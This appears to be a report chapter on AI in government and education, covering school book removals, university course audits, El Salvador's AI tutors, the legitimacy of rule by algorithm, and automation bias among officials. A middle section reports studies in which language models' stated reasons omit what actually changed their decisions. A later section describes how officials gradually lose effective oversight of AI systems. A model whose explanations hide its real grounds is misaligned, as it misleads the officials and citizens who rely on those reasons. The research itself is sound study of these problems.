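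School district officials in Mason City, Iowa, used ChatGPT to help decide which library books to remove. A 2023 state law required schools to remove books that described or depicted sex acts, and the officials said they could not read every book in time. They listed titles that people had often complained about and asked ChatGPT whether each one contained a description of a sex act. They then removed 19 books, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*.

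The state had made the rule and the district removed the books, so ChatGPT formally decided nothing. But officials treated a "yes" as enough to remove a book, so its role was close to recommending a default. A current model given the full text could answer the factual question far more reliably than ChatGPT did in 2023 without the text. The results would still depend on the officials' list, which left out books that nobody had complained about. A more accurate answer also could not show that the law was good.

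### Course reviews at Texas universities

Faculty normally decide what university courses cover, although a new Texas law gives regents appointed by the governor more authority over curricula. In autumn 2025, after a public row over a lesson on gender identity, the Texas A&M system promised to audit courses at all 12 of its universities. The Texas Tribune (2025) obtained emails showing that staff used AI software to search syllabuses and course descriptions. Korry Castillo, the system's chief strategy officer, asked the tool how many courses at one university discussed feminism and got a different number each time she reworded the question. The university system said that people, not software, would make any decisions about courses.

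Some of the variation may have come from the question, since a course on Victorian novels might discuss feminism for one week or all term. Experts told the Tribune that such tools only predict likely words and do not understand course content. This is out of date as a judgement of what AI can do with a syllabus, because current models read and compare documents well. T. Philip Nichols, who studies technology in schools at Baylor University, made the more lasting objection that a syllabus does not show how a teacher handles a topic. Even a tool that read syllabuses perfectly would miss this.

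The audit also shows how AI can give more power to people who already have authority. Castillo told colleagues to prepare for about 20 employees to make hundreds of queries each semester. If a university system has 10,000 courses and each syllabus takes 15 minutes to read, reading them all would take one employee 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work. The time required used to keep head office from inspecting most courses. With AI, a few officials can search the whole catalogue in an afternoon.

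At Texas A&M, those officials worked for a board that had just tightened its rules. University presidents must now approve any course that could be seen as advocating "race and gender ideology", and professors may not teach material not on the approved syllabus. The search terms partly determine which courses get attention, but Castillo said she would share them with staff in person or by phone, and the system did not give the Tribune its list. Professors therefore cannot check whether the searches match the board's policy.

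Administrators at Texas State University flagged 280 courses in October 2025 and told faculty to rewrite titles, descriptions and learning outcomes by 10 December. They also gave faculty a prompt for an AI writing assistant, with instructions to find language that signalled advocacy or ideological commitments and to write three alternatives without it. Officials suggested renaming a course called "Combating Racism in Healthcare" as "Race and Public Health in America". The university would not explain how it had flagged the courses, so it is unclear whether AI was involved in flagging them.

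Faculty still wrote the final descriptions, but those who missed the deadline risked losing their courses from the spring schedule. PEN America, a group that defends free expression, says the university did not explain how to appeal decisions about course content. Under that pressure, accepting one of the assistant's three versions was the easy choice. Whoever wrote the prompt could therefore influence 280 course descriptions without editing any of them.

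### AI tutors across a school system

El Salvador plans to put AI tutors in all its public schools. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would bring its language model Grok to more than 5,000 schools and over a million pupils within two years. xAI (2025) says it will develop the system with the government, and that the tutoring will be "curriculum-aligned" and adjust to each pupil's pace, preferences and mastery.

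The education ministry formally keeps the power to set what pupils must learn, but an AI tutor can cover every topic on the ministry's list and still choose the examples and emphasis. Those choices matter little in teaching fractions but a great deal in teaching the country's civil war, which ended in 1992, or the mass arrests of suspected gang members that began in 2022. The supplier can also change the model for every school at once. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X after a change to its instructions, which xAI then reversed.

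El Salvador's government has published impressive test results, but they are hard to attribute to Grok. The reform began with ten schools in 2024, before the xAI agreement, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). Two other suppliers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, are also helping to develop the tools, according to El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026).

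In June 2026, 1,198 pupils from 171 pilot schools took PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's international test that lets individual schools compare themselves with other countries. President Nayib Bukele announced that their scores were comparable with the 2022 averages of Germany and Sweden, Minero (2026) reported in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*. After criticism, he said the schools were not a representative sample. They had joined because they had basic buildings, internet access and communities willing to take part. He also said the AI tutors alone could not explain the gains, because the pilot included teacher training and other support, according to Carranza (2026), in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*.

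National scores also rose between 2022 and 2025, by 12 points in science, three in mathematics and two in reading, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026). The tutors had reached only a small share of schools by then, so they can hardly explain the rise. More than 1,000 schools now take part, and Bukele wants to include all the rest within 18 months. The ministry could measure the programme's effect by randomising the order in which schools join and comparing early schools with late ones. This would add little burden, because most schools have to wait anyway.

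The World Bank (2026) is lending $501 million for a wider programme that the ministry runs in grades 2 to 11. The bank pays out the money as the country improves learning, uses technology more effectively and strengthens its institutions. The payments for learning give the ministry a good reason to check whether the tutors work, but those for using technology could make it more costly to withdraw them.

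Some schools have built the whole day around such software. Alpha School, a private network that began in Austin, Texas, teaches academic lessons through adaptive software for about two hours a day, while adults called guides motivate the pupils. Parents who choose the school leave the choice of software to the company. Alpha reports that its pupils progress unusually fast, but many of their families pay tens of thousands of dollars a year, so the results are weak evidence of how other pupils would do.

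People connected with Alpha also applied to open publicly funded charter schools, which need a public authority's permission. Arizona approved one in December 2024. Pennsylvania rejected another in January 2025, partly because the applicants had not shown how their tools would follow the state's academic standards. The states let the company set the pace of lessons but still decided whether to fund it.

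In September 2026, the two largest US school districts restricted pupils' use of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Public authorities made these choices openly and can reverse them, though researchers may disagree about whether the restrictions were wise.

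### What pupils learn with AI

The evidence on learning is mixed, and much of the research cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes. The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, draws on a collection of 1,686 papers and identifies 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect. Only five of the 28 newest studies of tools for students took place in American schools.

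Students generally did better when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it do the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation sooner but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. American high-school students who learned with an interactive AI tool did better than those with a digital textbook, immediately and several days later. In several other experiments, students who used AI did no better than those who used ordinary materials or practice software.

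Walker and colleagues call adaptive sequencing promising, which supports giving tutors some control over order and pace. But the lasting gains they describe appeared in tests three days to a week after the lessons, and there is no good evidence about longer periods. One chatbot meant to help teachers lowered achievement among students of weaker teachers, perhaps because judging and adapting a chatbot's suggestions takes expertise that the teachers most likely to rely on it may lack.

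The more enthusiastic summaries of research on AI in education deserve suspicion. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that each pooled earlier research. All 39 reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws in them.

Even perfect studies of this kind would not settle who should choose the content, because they measure how well students learn material that someone has already picked. A trial can show that a tutor teaches the water cycle in half the time a textbook takes, but not whether the time saved should go to poetry, a second language or football. If AI tutors proved twice as effective as teachers, there would be a very strong case for letting them set the pace, but only a slightly stronger case than before for letting them write the national curriculum.

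### Pupils as future judges

Unlike most budgets, a curriculum helps to form the voters who will later judge it. Suppose 30 per cent of adults approve of a new history curriculum, compared with 80 per cent of the people who study it at school. If these younger people replace 2 per cent of the electorate each year, approval reaches 50 per cent after 20 years, even if nobody changes their mind. A poll at that point would be weak evidence of the curriculum's quality, because either a good or a bad curriculum could win approval in this way.

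There is evidence that schooling can change political views. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied a Chinese textbook reform that provinces introduced in different years between 2004 and 2010. The staggered timing let them compare similar students who had used the old and new books. Peking University students taught from the new books trusted officials more and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended.

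The American political philosopher Amy Gutmann proposed limits on political control of education in *Democratic Education* (1987). She accepts that every society shapes its children, and wants citizens to do so deliberately and together. But she argues that even a democratic majority must respect two principles. Nonrepression forbids the state, or any group within it, to use education to restrict rational deliberation about different ideas of the good life and the good society. Nondiscrimination forbids excluding any educable child from an education adequate for taking part in democratic politics.

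These principles offer a way around the problem of future approval, because one can ask whether schooling left former pupils able to reject what they learned rather than whether they like it. The history tutor that never brings slower pupils to the constitution violates nondiscrimination, even though nobody meant to exclude them. A tutor that answered every question about the monarchy with arguments for keeping it would violate nonrepression, even if each argument were accurate.

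Gutmann's principles can also support restrictions on teachers. Texas State discouraged learning outcomes that require students to hold a belief or become activists. Her principle of nonrepression gives some support to that policy, because a professor who grades students on their commitments also restricts deliberation. Texas A&M's ban on teaching anything outside the approved syllabus is harder to defend, because a student's question can lead the class to a relevant argument that isn't on the syllabus, and the professor would then have to avoid it.

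The same objection applies to a human ministry as to an AI tutor, and the Chinese reform shows that a ministry can fail the test without any AI. The objection therefore cannot justify rejecting AI while leaving ministers unchecked. How easily people can notice and resist a slant also matters. Parents can read a printed textbook, but nobody can read a million private conversations with an AI tutor, although inspectors could sample them. Human authority over schools is often divided, as it is among Germany's states, and teachers everywhere depart from the textbook. Both limit how far a slant spreads, whereas one AI model could give the same slant to pupils in many countries at once. A country with a single compulsory textbook and obedient teachers already has little of this protection, and it might gain some by using AI tutors from several suppliers.

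An AI tutor could also influence what pupils later think about AI. Walker and colleagues report that working independently before consulting AI can reduce students' trust in it. A company that wants loyal users has a reason to design a tutor that pupils consult before trying the work themselves, and those pupils may grow up more willing to let AI make public decisions. This risk is unproven, because nobody has followed such pupils to voting age. Ministers have a similar reason to favour lessons that flatter their own party.

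Both ministers and companies have to deal with adults who went to school before the new curriculum and can judge it by values it did not give them. Some of its mistakes may still take years to appear. If younger voters replace 2 per cent of the electorate each year, the older group remains a majority for almost 25 years. That gives them time to remove a bad tutor, provided they can find out what it has been teaching.

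## Whether rule by algorithm can be legitimate

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind everyone. Better forecasts, faster war plans and more effective lessons would make AI useful to a government, but they would not give AI this right. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, accuracy, fairness, expertise or efficiency.

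Stone and Mittelstadt borrow three questions about power from the philosopher Seth Lazar: who holds it, how they use it, and what they use it for. Accuracy and fairness concern how someone uses power, while legitimacy concerns who is entitled to it. A finance minister may have the right to divide a budget even if he does it badly, and an economist doesn't gain that right by being able to do it better. A government can also act well without a right to rule. South Africa's apartheid government had no such right, but they think it could still permissibly enforce its laws against murder.

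Public acceptance is also a poor guide to legitimacy. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people rarely re-examine institutions they deal with every day, and that software can look more objective than it is. High approval in a survey would therefore be weak evidence that an AI system governs legitimately, though a government may have to give up a system that the public rejects.

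An official who already has the right to make a decision can usually use a new tool to make it. But Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the official's power needs a new justification when the tool brings in a new decision-maker or changes the power itself. Their example is COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. When American courts began using it, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over who stayed in jail before trial, but the company had not gone through the process that gave judges their authority. A firm whose training choices decide how a budget model weighs pensions against schools would be in a similar position.

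### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The best-known argument that algorithms undermine legitimacy comes from the philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Danaher focuses on opacity, meaning that people cannot understand how a system reaches its results, and leaves aside the worry that governments collect people's data in secret.

Danaher models his argument on one that the American philosopher David Estlund examined in order to reject it. It concerns epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, and Danaher sets it out roughly like this:

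1. There are outcomes, independent of the decision procedure, by which to judge public decisions.
2. Some people know better than others how to reach those outcomes.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, decisions are more likely to be legitimate if a knowledgeable elite makes them.

The competence argument for AI has almost the same structure, with machines in place of the elite. According to Danaher, Estlund objects that people must be able to understand and accept the reasons for the power that others hold over them. Experts may not be able to say how they know what they know, or may be unable to explain it to anyone else. Danaher thinks this is even more likely with algorithms, and continues:

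5. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
6. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
7. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the sixth premise with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so books may sit next to saucepans. Anyone can understand that this is meant to save space and time, but no worker can find an item without the software. He fears that governments will adopt one helpful system after another until public decisions work the same way.

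In his view, respecting taxpayers as equals requires that they can examine and criticise the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders. They need not follow every calculation, but knowing that the system picks out likely evaders is not enough. He says this is hard to achieve because companies and governments keep many systems secret, trained systems generate their own rules, and each new program runs on top of many others.

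These reasons apply well to a trained predictor but poorly to a fixed formula. If a government replaced closed-door bargaining over school buildings with a published formula, it would be relying more on an algorithm, but members of parliament would understand the result better. So premise 6 is true only of some algorithms, and it also matters what the algorithm replaces.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures, so he weighs the loss of understanding against benefits such as catching more tax evaders or reducing officials' biases. He does not want governments to give up algorithms, and he considers four ways to keep people involved.

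| Remedy | How it would help | Danaher's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A person can examine and overrule the algorithm | Some systems are too complex to review, and only experts could review the rest |
| Mental enhancement | Drugs or implants help people reason and remember | Modest improvements would not let anyone follow a calculation over billions of records |
| Watching the authorities | Citizens use cameras and sensors to record how officials treat them | A recording does not explain a calculation |
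| Partnership with machines | Each citizen has an AI assistant, or joins their own mind to a computer | Citizens would depend on whoever built the assistant and might simply defer to it, while joining minds to computers is speculative |

He concludes, without much optimism, that the best hope may be to combine a legal right to human review with some form of enhancement.

The personal assistant has become far more realistic since 2016. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that language models can already explain official decisions in terms the people affected understand, if they have the case record, the criteria and the findings. A citizen could also ask models from several competing companies, which would make her less dependent on any one of them. Danaher's worry about deference is harder to answer. He points out that the best human players were not the best partners for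 chess computers, because they were too inclined to second-guess the machine. If a citizen asks an assistant whether the budget is fair and accepts its answer, she is trusting two systems she doesn't understand instead of one.

### Whether human government meets the same standard

Some philosophers reply that human governments also fail the standard set by premise 5. In 2010 the psychologists Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer reviewed research on judges and found that the reasons judges gave for sentences were an unreliable guide to what had influenced them. In one study of bail, judges said they considered many factors, including a defendant's ties to the community, but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Voters also know little about how officials decide, and many sensibly spend their time on other things because one vote hardly ever changes a result.

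On this view, a lack of understanding makes a decision less legitimate, but better results can make up for the loss. Suppose a minister takes advice on school closures from an inspector who is right more often than she is but cannot explain his hunches. Most parents would want her to listen to him. If records show that overruling him leads to worse decisions, they would probably want her to defer to him. It then seems arbitrary to object when software with an even better record takes the inspector's place.

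The reply succeeds against a strict reading of premise 5. Finance officials turn down requests that parliament never hears about, and many staff at Veterans Affairs could not see who made the final decisions on their contracts. If people had to understand every procedure for it to be legitimate, hardly any government would qualify. Danaher accepts that citizens already defer to experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, but he considers this a compromise that societies should move beyond if they can, and he fears that algorithms will leave citizens understanding even less.

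But the comparison with the inspector works only because roofs either fail or hold, so an auditor can count his mistakes. There is no such test of how a minister weighs pensions against schools, and so no record of accuracy to make up for the lost understanding. The reply therefore supports deferring to opaque systems on questions of fact, but gives little support to deferring to them on what a budget is for.

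It also compares one official's mind with one machine, although governments do not rely on officials to understand their own minds. A committee can call an official to testify, a colleague can contradict her, and voters can remove the minister she works for. An AI system need not weaken these checks if a person still has to defend its decisions. But if ministers can answer every question by saying that the model decided, the government becomes less open, even if the model is no harder to understand than the official it replaced.

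Publishing a system's code may not help the people who most need to understand it. A construction company can pay analysts to study how the school fund works, while parents at a poor rural school probably cannot. A 900-page budget has the same problem. Governments could reduce it in both cases by paying for independent advisers.

### The duty to give public reasons

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a just society must treat its members as equals in a way that they can see. People disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests, so a ruler's private confidence in her own fairness is not enough.

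Political theorists have extended this idea from parliaments to the offices that carry out their laws. An office's decision must serve the lawmaker's ends and rest on reasons that connect it to those ends, and the people it affects must have access to those reasons. Machine learning often seems to fail these requirements about reasons. A trained predictor classifies a case by its resemblance to earlier cases, and that resemblance may not be a reason that applies to the case itself. An official who refused a woman a pension because people with similar records often cheat would be judging her by what others had done. If the predictor is opaque, she might never learn that this was why she was refused.

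The complaint about resemblance is weaker for choices made for a whole society. Parliament does no wrong by building more schools where statistics predict more children. Opacity remains a problem, but one version of the argument allows an opaque system if the government gives public reasons for adopting it and people can appeal to a body that does not use such a system. Parliament could then adopt the roof predictor because it missed fewer dangerous roofs than the inspectors did, as long as a head teacher could ask a human inspector to check the building.

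The law also requires officials to give reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists reasoned decisions, participation and review among the principles that make government coercion recognisably lawful. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that European Union law imposes a general duty to state reasons, and that an American agency may later elaborate on the reason it relied on when it made a decision but may not supply a new one.

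A language model's justification for a budget meets this legal duty only if it describes what the decision actually depended on. A clear justification doesn't show that it does, because the model could write an equally clear one for a different budget within seconds.

### Whether models give their real reasons

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They usually cannot read this directly from a model's internal numbers, so they change the input and observe how the model responds. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simple version of this test, in which a faithful explanation should mention a detail if adding it to the question changes the model's decision.

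*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to seven models that decided on job interviews, loans and university places. Another model suggested details that might affect the decisions, such as the applicant's name, and produced pairs of applications meant to differ in only one of them. The researchers looked for details that changed decisions but that the deciding model cited in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where its decision flipped.

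They found such hidden influences in every model. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion than for those from the majority one, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. Given two applications with identical finances, it called the debts an insurmountable problem in one and said good credit outweighed them in the other. Across the models, the hidden influences shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and those linked to gender or ethnicity favoured women and minorities. Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer hidden influences, partly because it openly discussed applicants' backgrounds.

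The effects are small, and some of the paired applications may have differed in more than the intended detail. The researchers also tested yes-or-no decisions about individuals, not budgets. But a finance ministry could easily adapt the method by swapping the names of two regions and checking whether the money moves with the names.

More encouraging evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Other models served as the observers. They saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a slightly different one, with and without its explanation. The researchers then calculated

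gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about its own decisions that outsiders lack.

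Explanations misled every observer in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 6 to 9 per cent for the leading companies' models. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation was that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although a legislator who had read the explanation would have expected it to go straight on again.

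Other faults, such as false factual claims, are easier to catch. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between short profiles and say what a rejected one lacked. In a pilot with three models, about 32 per cent of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. If a model's stated reason for cutting a region's funding was that the region had sent no cost estimate, the region could refute it by producing the estimate. Omissions are harder to spot. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes reasoning that makes no false claim about a decision's cause but leaves out important parts of it.

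There is also some doubt about how well such tests measure faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain its decision may change that decision, and that a single run is weak evidence because the model's answers vary between runs.

A model's written justification is therefore some evidence of what it relied on, but does not by itself satisfy the duty to give reasons. The same is true of the judges in the bail study. A model is easier to check in one respect, because an auditor can change one fact in a case and rerun the model many times, while a judge rehearing the case would remember the first hearing. This test works only if the government keeps the exact version of the model that made the decision.

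A parliament can also ask for reasons specific enough to determine the result. Suppose the reason given in a model's report is that pupils in poor buildings should come first. If parliament divides the 900 million in proportion to the number of such pupils, the north gets 540 million, the coast 270 million and the south 90 million. If it moves as many pupils as possible out of poor buildings, the north gets 600 million, the coast 300 million and the south nothing. The stated reason fits both divisions, so whether the south gets 90 million depends on something that is not in the report. If the report instead gives a formula that members can work through themselves, they can judge the formula on its merits, so what went on inside the model matters much less.

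### A referendum on an accurate allocator

Philosophers have offered several grounds for legitimacy, which can lead to different verdicts on the same system. Suppose a country gives an AI the power to divide its school-building fund every year, with the objective of moving as many pupils as possible out of poor buildings. Auditors find that it predicts costs and roof failures better than the ministry did, but nobody can follow its calculations. In a referendum, 60 per cent of voters approve both the system and its objective. In one version of the case, the AI's power lapses each year unless parliament renews it, and in the other it has no end date.

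Output legitimacy is the view that good results for the public can justify the power to decide. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf contrasted it with input legitimacy, which comes from following the people's expressed wishes. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) compares democratic views with a related idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. For Raz, an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. Tourists on a wildlife trip, for example, do better to leave when the guide tells them to.

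Judged by results, the allocator is legitimate in both versions, and would have been without the referendum. Many people will find that as hard to accept as the case of the friend whose savings someone else could invest better. The justification lasts only as long as the good results. If a software update in the sixth year makes the forecasts worse, the allocator is no longer legitimate by this standard, but it keeps deciding until someone notices. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want the yearly renewal, provided parliament looks at the audits before it votes.

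Accurate forecasts also cannot show that it was right to leave the south with nothing. The philosopher Fabienne Peter combines two grounds for legitimacy. A legitimate decision reflects what a government ought to do when that is clear. She thinks it is unclear for most political decisions, and a legitimate decision then settles citizens' conflicting claims, for example by a vote. On this view, the allocator's record could justify using it to predict roof failures, but voters would need to approve its objective. Rubel and colleagues think Peter is on the right track but warn that a vote cannot legitimise a policy that is harmful enough.

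Stone and Mittelstadt find democratic authorisation the most promising basis for the legitimacy of automated systems. They reject individual consent as a basis for high-stakes decisions, because people cannot refuse a system that has no alternative or give informed agreement to one they don't understand. Democracy instead gives all citizens equal influence over who decides. Drawing on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, Stone and Mittelstadt say that citizens should choose their representatives, have a say in the policies those representatives will carry out, and be able to contest the results. Citizens don't need to settle technical details. Parliament sets rules for insurance companies without fixing each premium, and it could treat an automated allocator the same way.

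The allocator does well by this standard if parliament must renew its power each year. Voters approved its objective, and they can elect a parliament that will change the objective or let the power lapse. The 40 per cent who voted against it can try again at the next election. If the supplier replaces the model, members of parliament can ask whether it is still the system that voters approved.

Unless voters renew the mandate, the share of the electorate that approved it will shrink. If new voters replace 2 per cent of the electorate each year, 40 per cent of voters after 20 years will never have had a say. Even with full turnout in the referendum and a 60 per cent yes vote, those who voted yes would then make up only 36 per cent of the electorate, assuming supporters and opponents left it at the same rate.

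Old laws also bind people who never voted on them, and few think that every tax law should expire each year. But a tax law is the same in its twentieth year as in its first, while the allocator makes a new decision every year that nobody has read in advance. The arrangement seems weaker but not illegitimate if parliament can still end the allocator's power by an ordinary vote, because citizens can then change it through elections. Without that power, one generation of voters has taken away the equal influence of the next, and the referendum cannot justify that.

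Public reasons are a third possible ground for legitimacy. The American philosopher John Rawls held that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt think this test works for basic rights but leaves most detailed questions open, because reasonable people disagree about them. For example, it would rule out an allocator that favoured the schools of one religion, but it would not settle how many schools parliament should accept closing needlessly to catch one dangerous roof.

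The government can give everyone a reason for using the allocator, which is its record in pursuing an objective that voters chose, so the allocator's opacity does not make it fail this test outright. Danaher would probably want more, because voters know what the allocator is for but not which factors drive its choices. Yearly renewal partly answers this objection, because a minister has to tell parliament each year why the south still gets nothing, and its members can dispute her answer. Without renewal, a mother in the south who asks the same question in the twelfth year will hear the reason that voters accepted at the start, and nobody has to tell her whether it still holds.

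## How officials can lose control without deciding to

A yearly vote on an AI allocator protects the public only if somebody can judge what the allocator has done. Members of parliament rely on the minister's answers, and the minister relies on officials who check the system's work. Those officials can lose real authority, meaning effective control over decisions, even while the law stays the same and a person still signs every decision. This can happen without anyone planning it, and everyone involved may be acting sensibly.

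### How a signature becomes a formality

Suppose a finance ministry uses an AI system to recommend a figure for each of the 2,000 lines in its budget, and its officials have 40 working hours between them to review the figures before the minister signs. That leaves 72 seconds for each line, which is enough to spot a misplaced zero but not to judge whether a road is worth building. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the officials can check 240 lines, or 12 per cent, and must take the other 1,760 on trust.

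The officials could choose at random which 240 lines to check. If 5 per cent of the 2,000 recommendations are bad, they will find about 12 of the 100 bad ones and let 88 through. But they will also have a fair estimate of how often the system goes wrong, and can send the whole budget back if the rate is too high. Officials who are short of time therefore lose control over single lines before they lose control over the system. The shortage is likely to grow, because AI makes recommendations easy to produce. If the ministry next asks for a figure for every school, clinic and road scheme, and the 2,000 lines become 20,000, the same officials will have seven seconds for each.

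Rules meant to keep officials responsible can weaken their control. When a system recommends a default, an official who departs from it has to explain why in writing. If each explanation takes 20 minutes, she can make at most 120 changes in 40 hours, or 6 per cent of the lines, even if reading the lines takes no time. Changing a figure also carries more personal risk than accepting it, because she can blame the system for a bad figure she accepted, while the file shows that a mistaken change was hers. The ministry could even this out by requiring written reasons for accepting figures too, but she doesn't have time to write them.

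After a few years, someone will probably ask why the ministry still employs so many analysts. Suppose it has 100 and stops replacing the tenth who leave each year. It will have 59 after five years and 35 after ten, and those who stay will have spent the decade checking the system's figures instead of working out their own. The minister may still have the legal right to switch the system off, but she would have to write a budget with about a third of the original staff. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that people stop training for work they expect AI to take over, so the shortage of skills can begin before the ministry cuts any jobs. Having several suppliers would let the minister replace a bad one, but the ministry would still depend on AI.

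Even a minister who foresees this may put their ministry at a disadvantage by not using AI. For example, the transport and health ministries might compete for the same money, with each normally sending the finance ministry 30 detailed requests. If transport starts using AI and sends 300, health has good reason to do the same. The finance ministry cannot read 600 requests, so it has good reason to let AI read them. All three ministries might have preferred the old arrangement, in which people wrote and read 60 requests.

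Parliament could end that race by limiting each ministry to 30 requests, but nobody can impose such a limit on rival states. Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states as one of the main pressures on governments to delegate, along with lower administrative costs and leaders' wish for more predictable officials. Competitive pressure is real but easy to overstate, because checking a proposal, like checking a military plan, often takes much less time than AI saves in writing it.

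A ministry can therefore end up like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model through many separate decisions about staffing, forms and deadlines, none of them explicitly about authority.

### What people do with AI advice

The 72 seconds matter less if officials use them well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Researchers also study the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

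A recent experiment, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), found both in the same people. It recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, whose work includes helping people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers set each chatbot's accuracy in advance, at between 53 and 100 per cent.

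The caseworkers who worked alone got 49 per cent of the answers right. Those with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, got 76 per cent. But on the easy questions, the ones caseworkers most often got right without help, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On the hardest questions, those working alone scored 22 per cent. Those whose chatbot was always right scored 65 per cent, although they could have scored 100 by copying its answers.

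A manager could take these results as a reason to remove the caseworkers, since the best chatbots would have scored about 20 points higher without them. That would be right for this test, where experts had verified one correct answer to every question, but a budget has no single correct answer. A ministry could still make the same comparison on the factual parts of a budget, such as cost forecasts, and as a result drop a review that was also its only check on priorities.

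Community health workers in India were more inclined to accept a chatbot's answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that they followed 85 per cent of its correct answers and 59 per cent of its wrong ones. The questions were simple, on topics such as vaccination schedules, and the workers already knew the answers.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, labelled as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier images, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public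 in 9 per cent. Both groups more often made the mistake of rejecting correct advice.

These percentages appear to include the trials in which the AI was right, about half the total. If so, the chance of giving in to wrong advice was roughly twice as high, at 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may have helped. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of their practice answers right compared with 52 per cent for the public, and people who are sure of their own answer need advice less. More encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

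In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples also followed wrong AI advice fairly rarely. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one 38 times, or about 7 per cent, and used good advice to correct a mistake 29 times. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

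Effort and expertise probably explain part of the difference between studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. That supports the worry about the 20-minute explanation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, while five of the nine that found it used online workers with no stake in the result.

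A finance official who knows her field and has to answer for the budget would therefore probably catch more errors than an online worker. But most of these experiments gave people far more bad advice than a good system would. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An official whose system has been right 500 times in a row has much less reason to stay alert than cadets who received wrong advice about half the time. None of the experiments followed people for years while their own skills faded.

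### Failure by success

If AI works well at first, these losses could be hard to see. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this danger "failure by success". Early gains in speed and cost win support for AI, so governments use it more widely. Its decisions then become harder to assess, challenge and take back, and the public turns against it.

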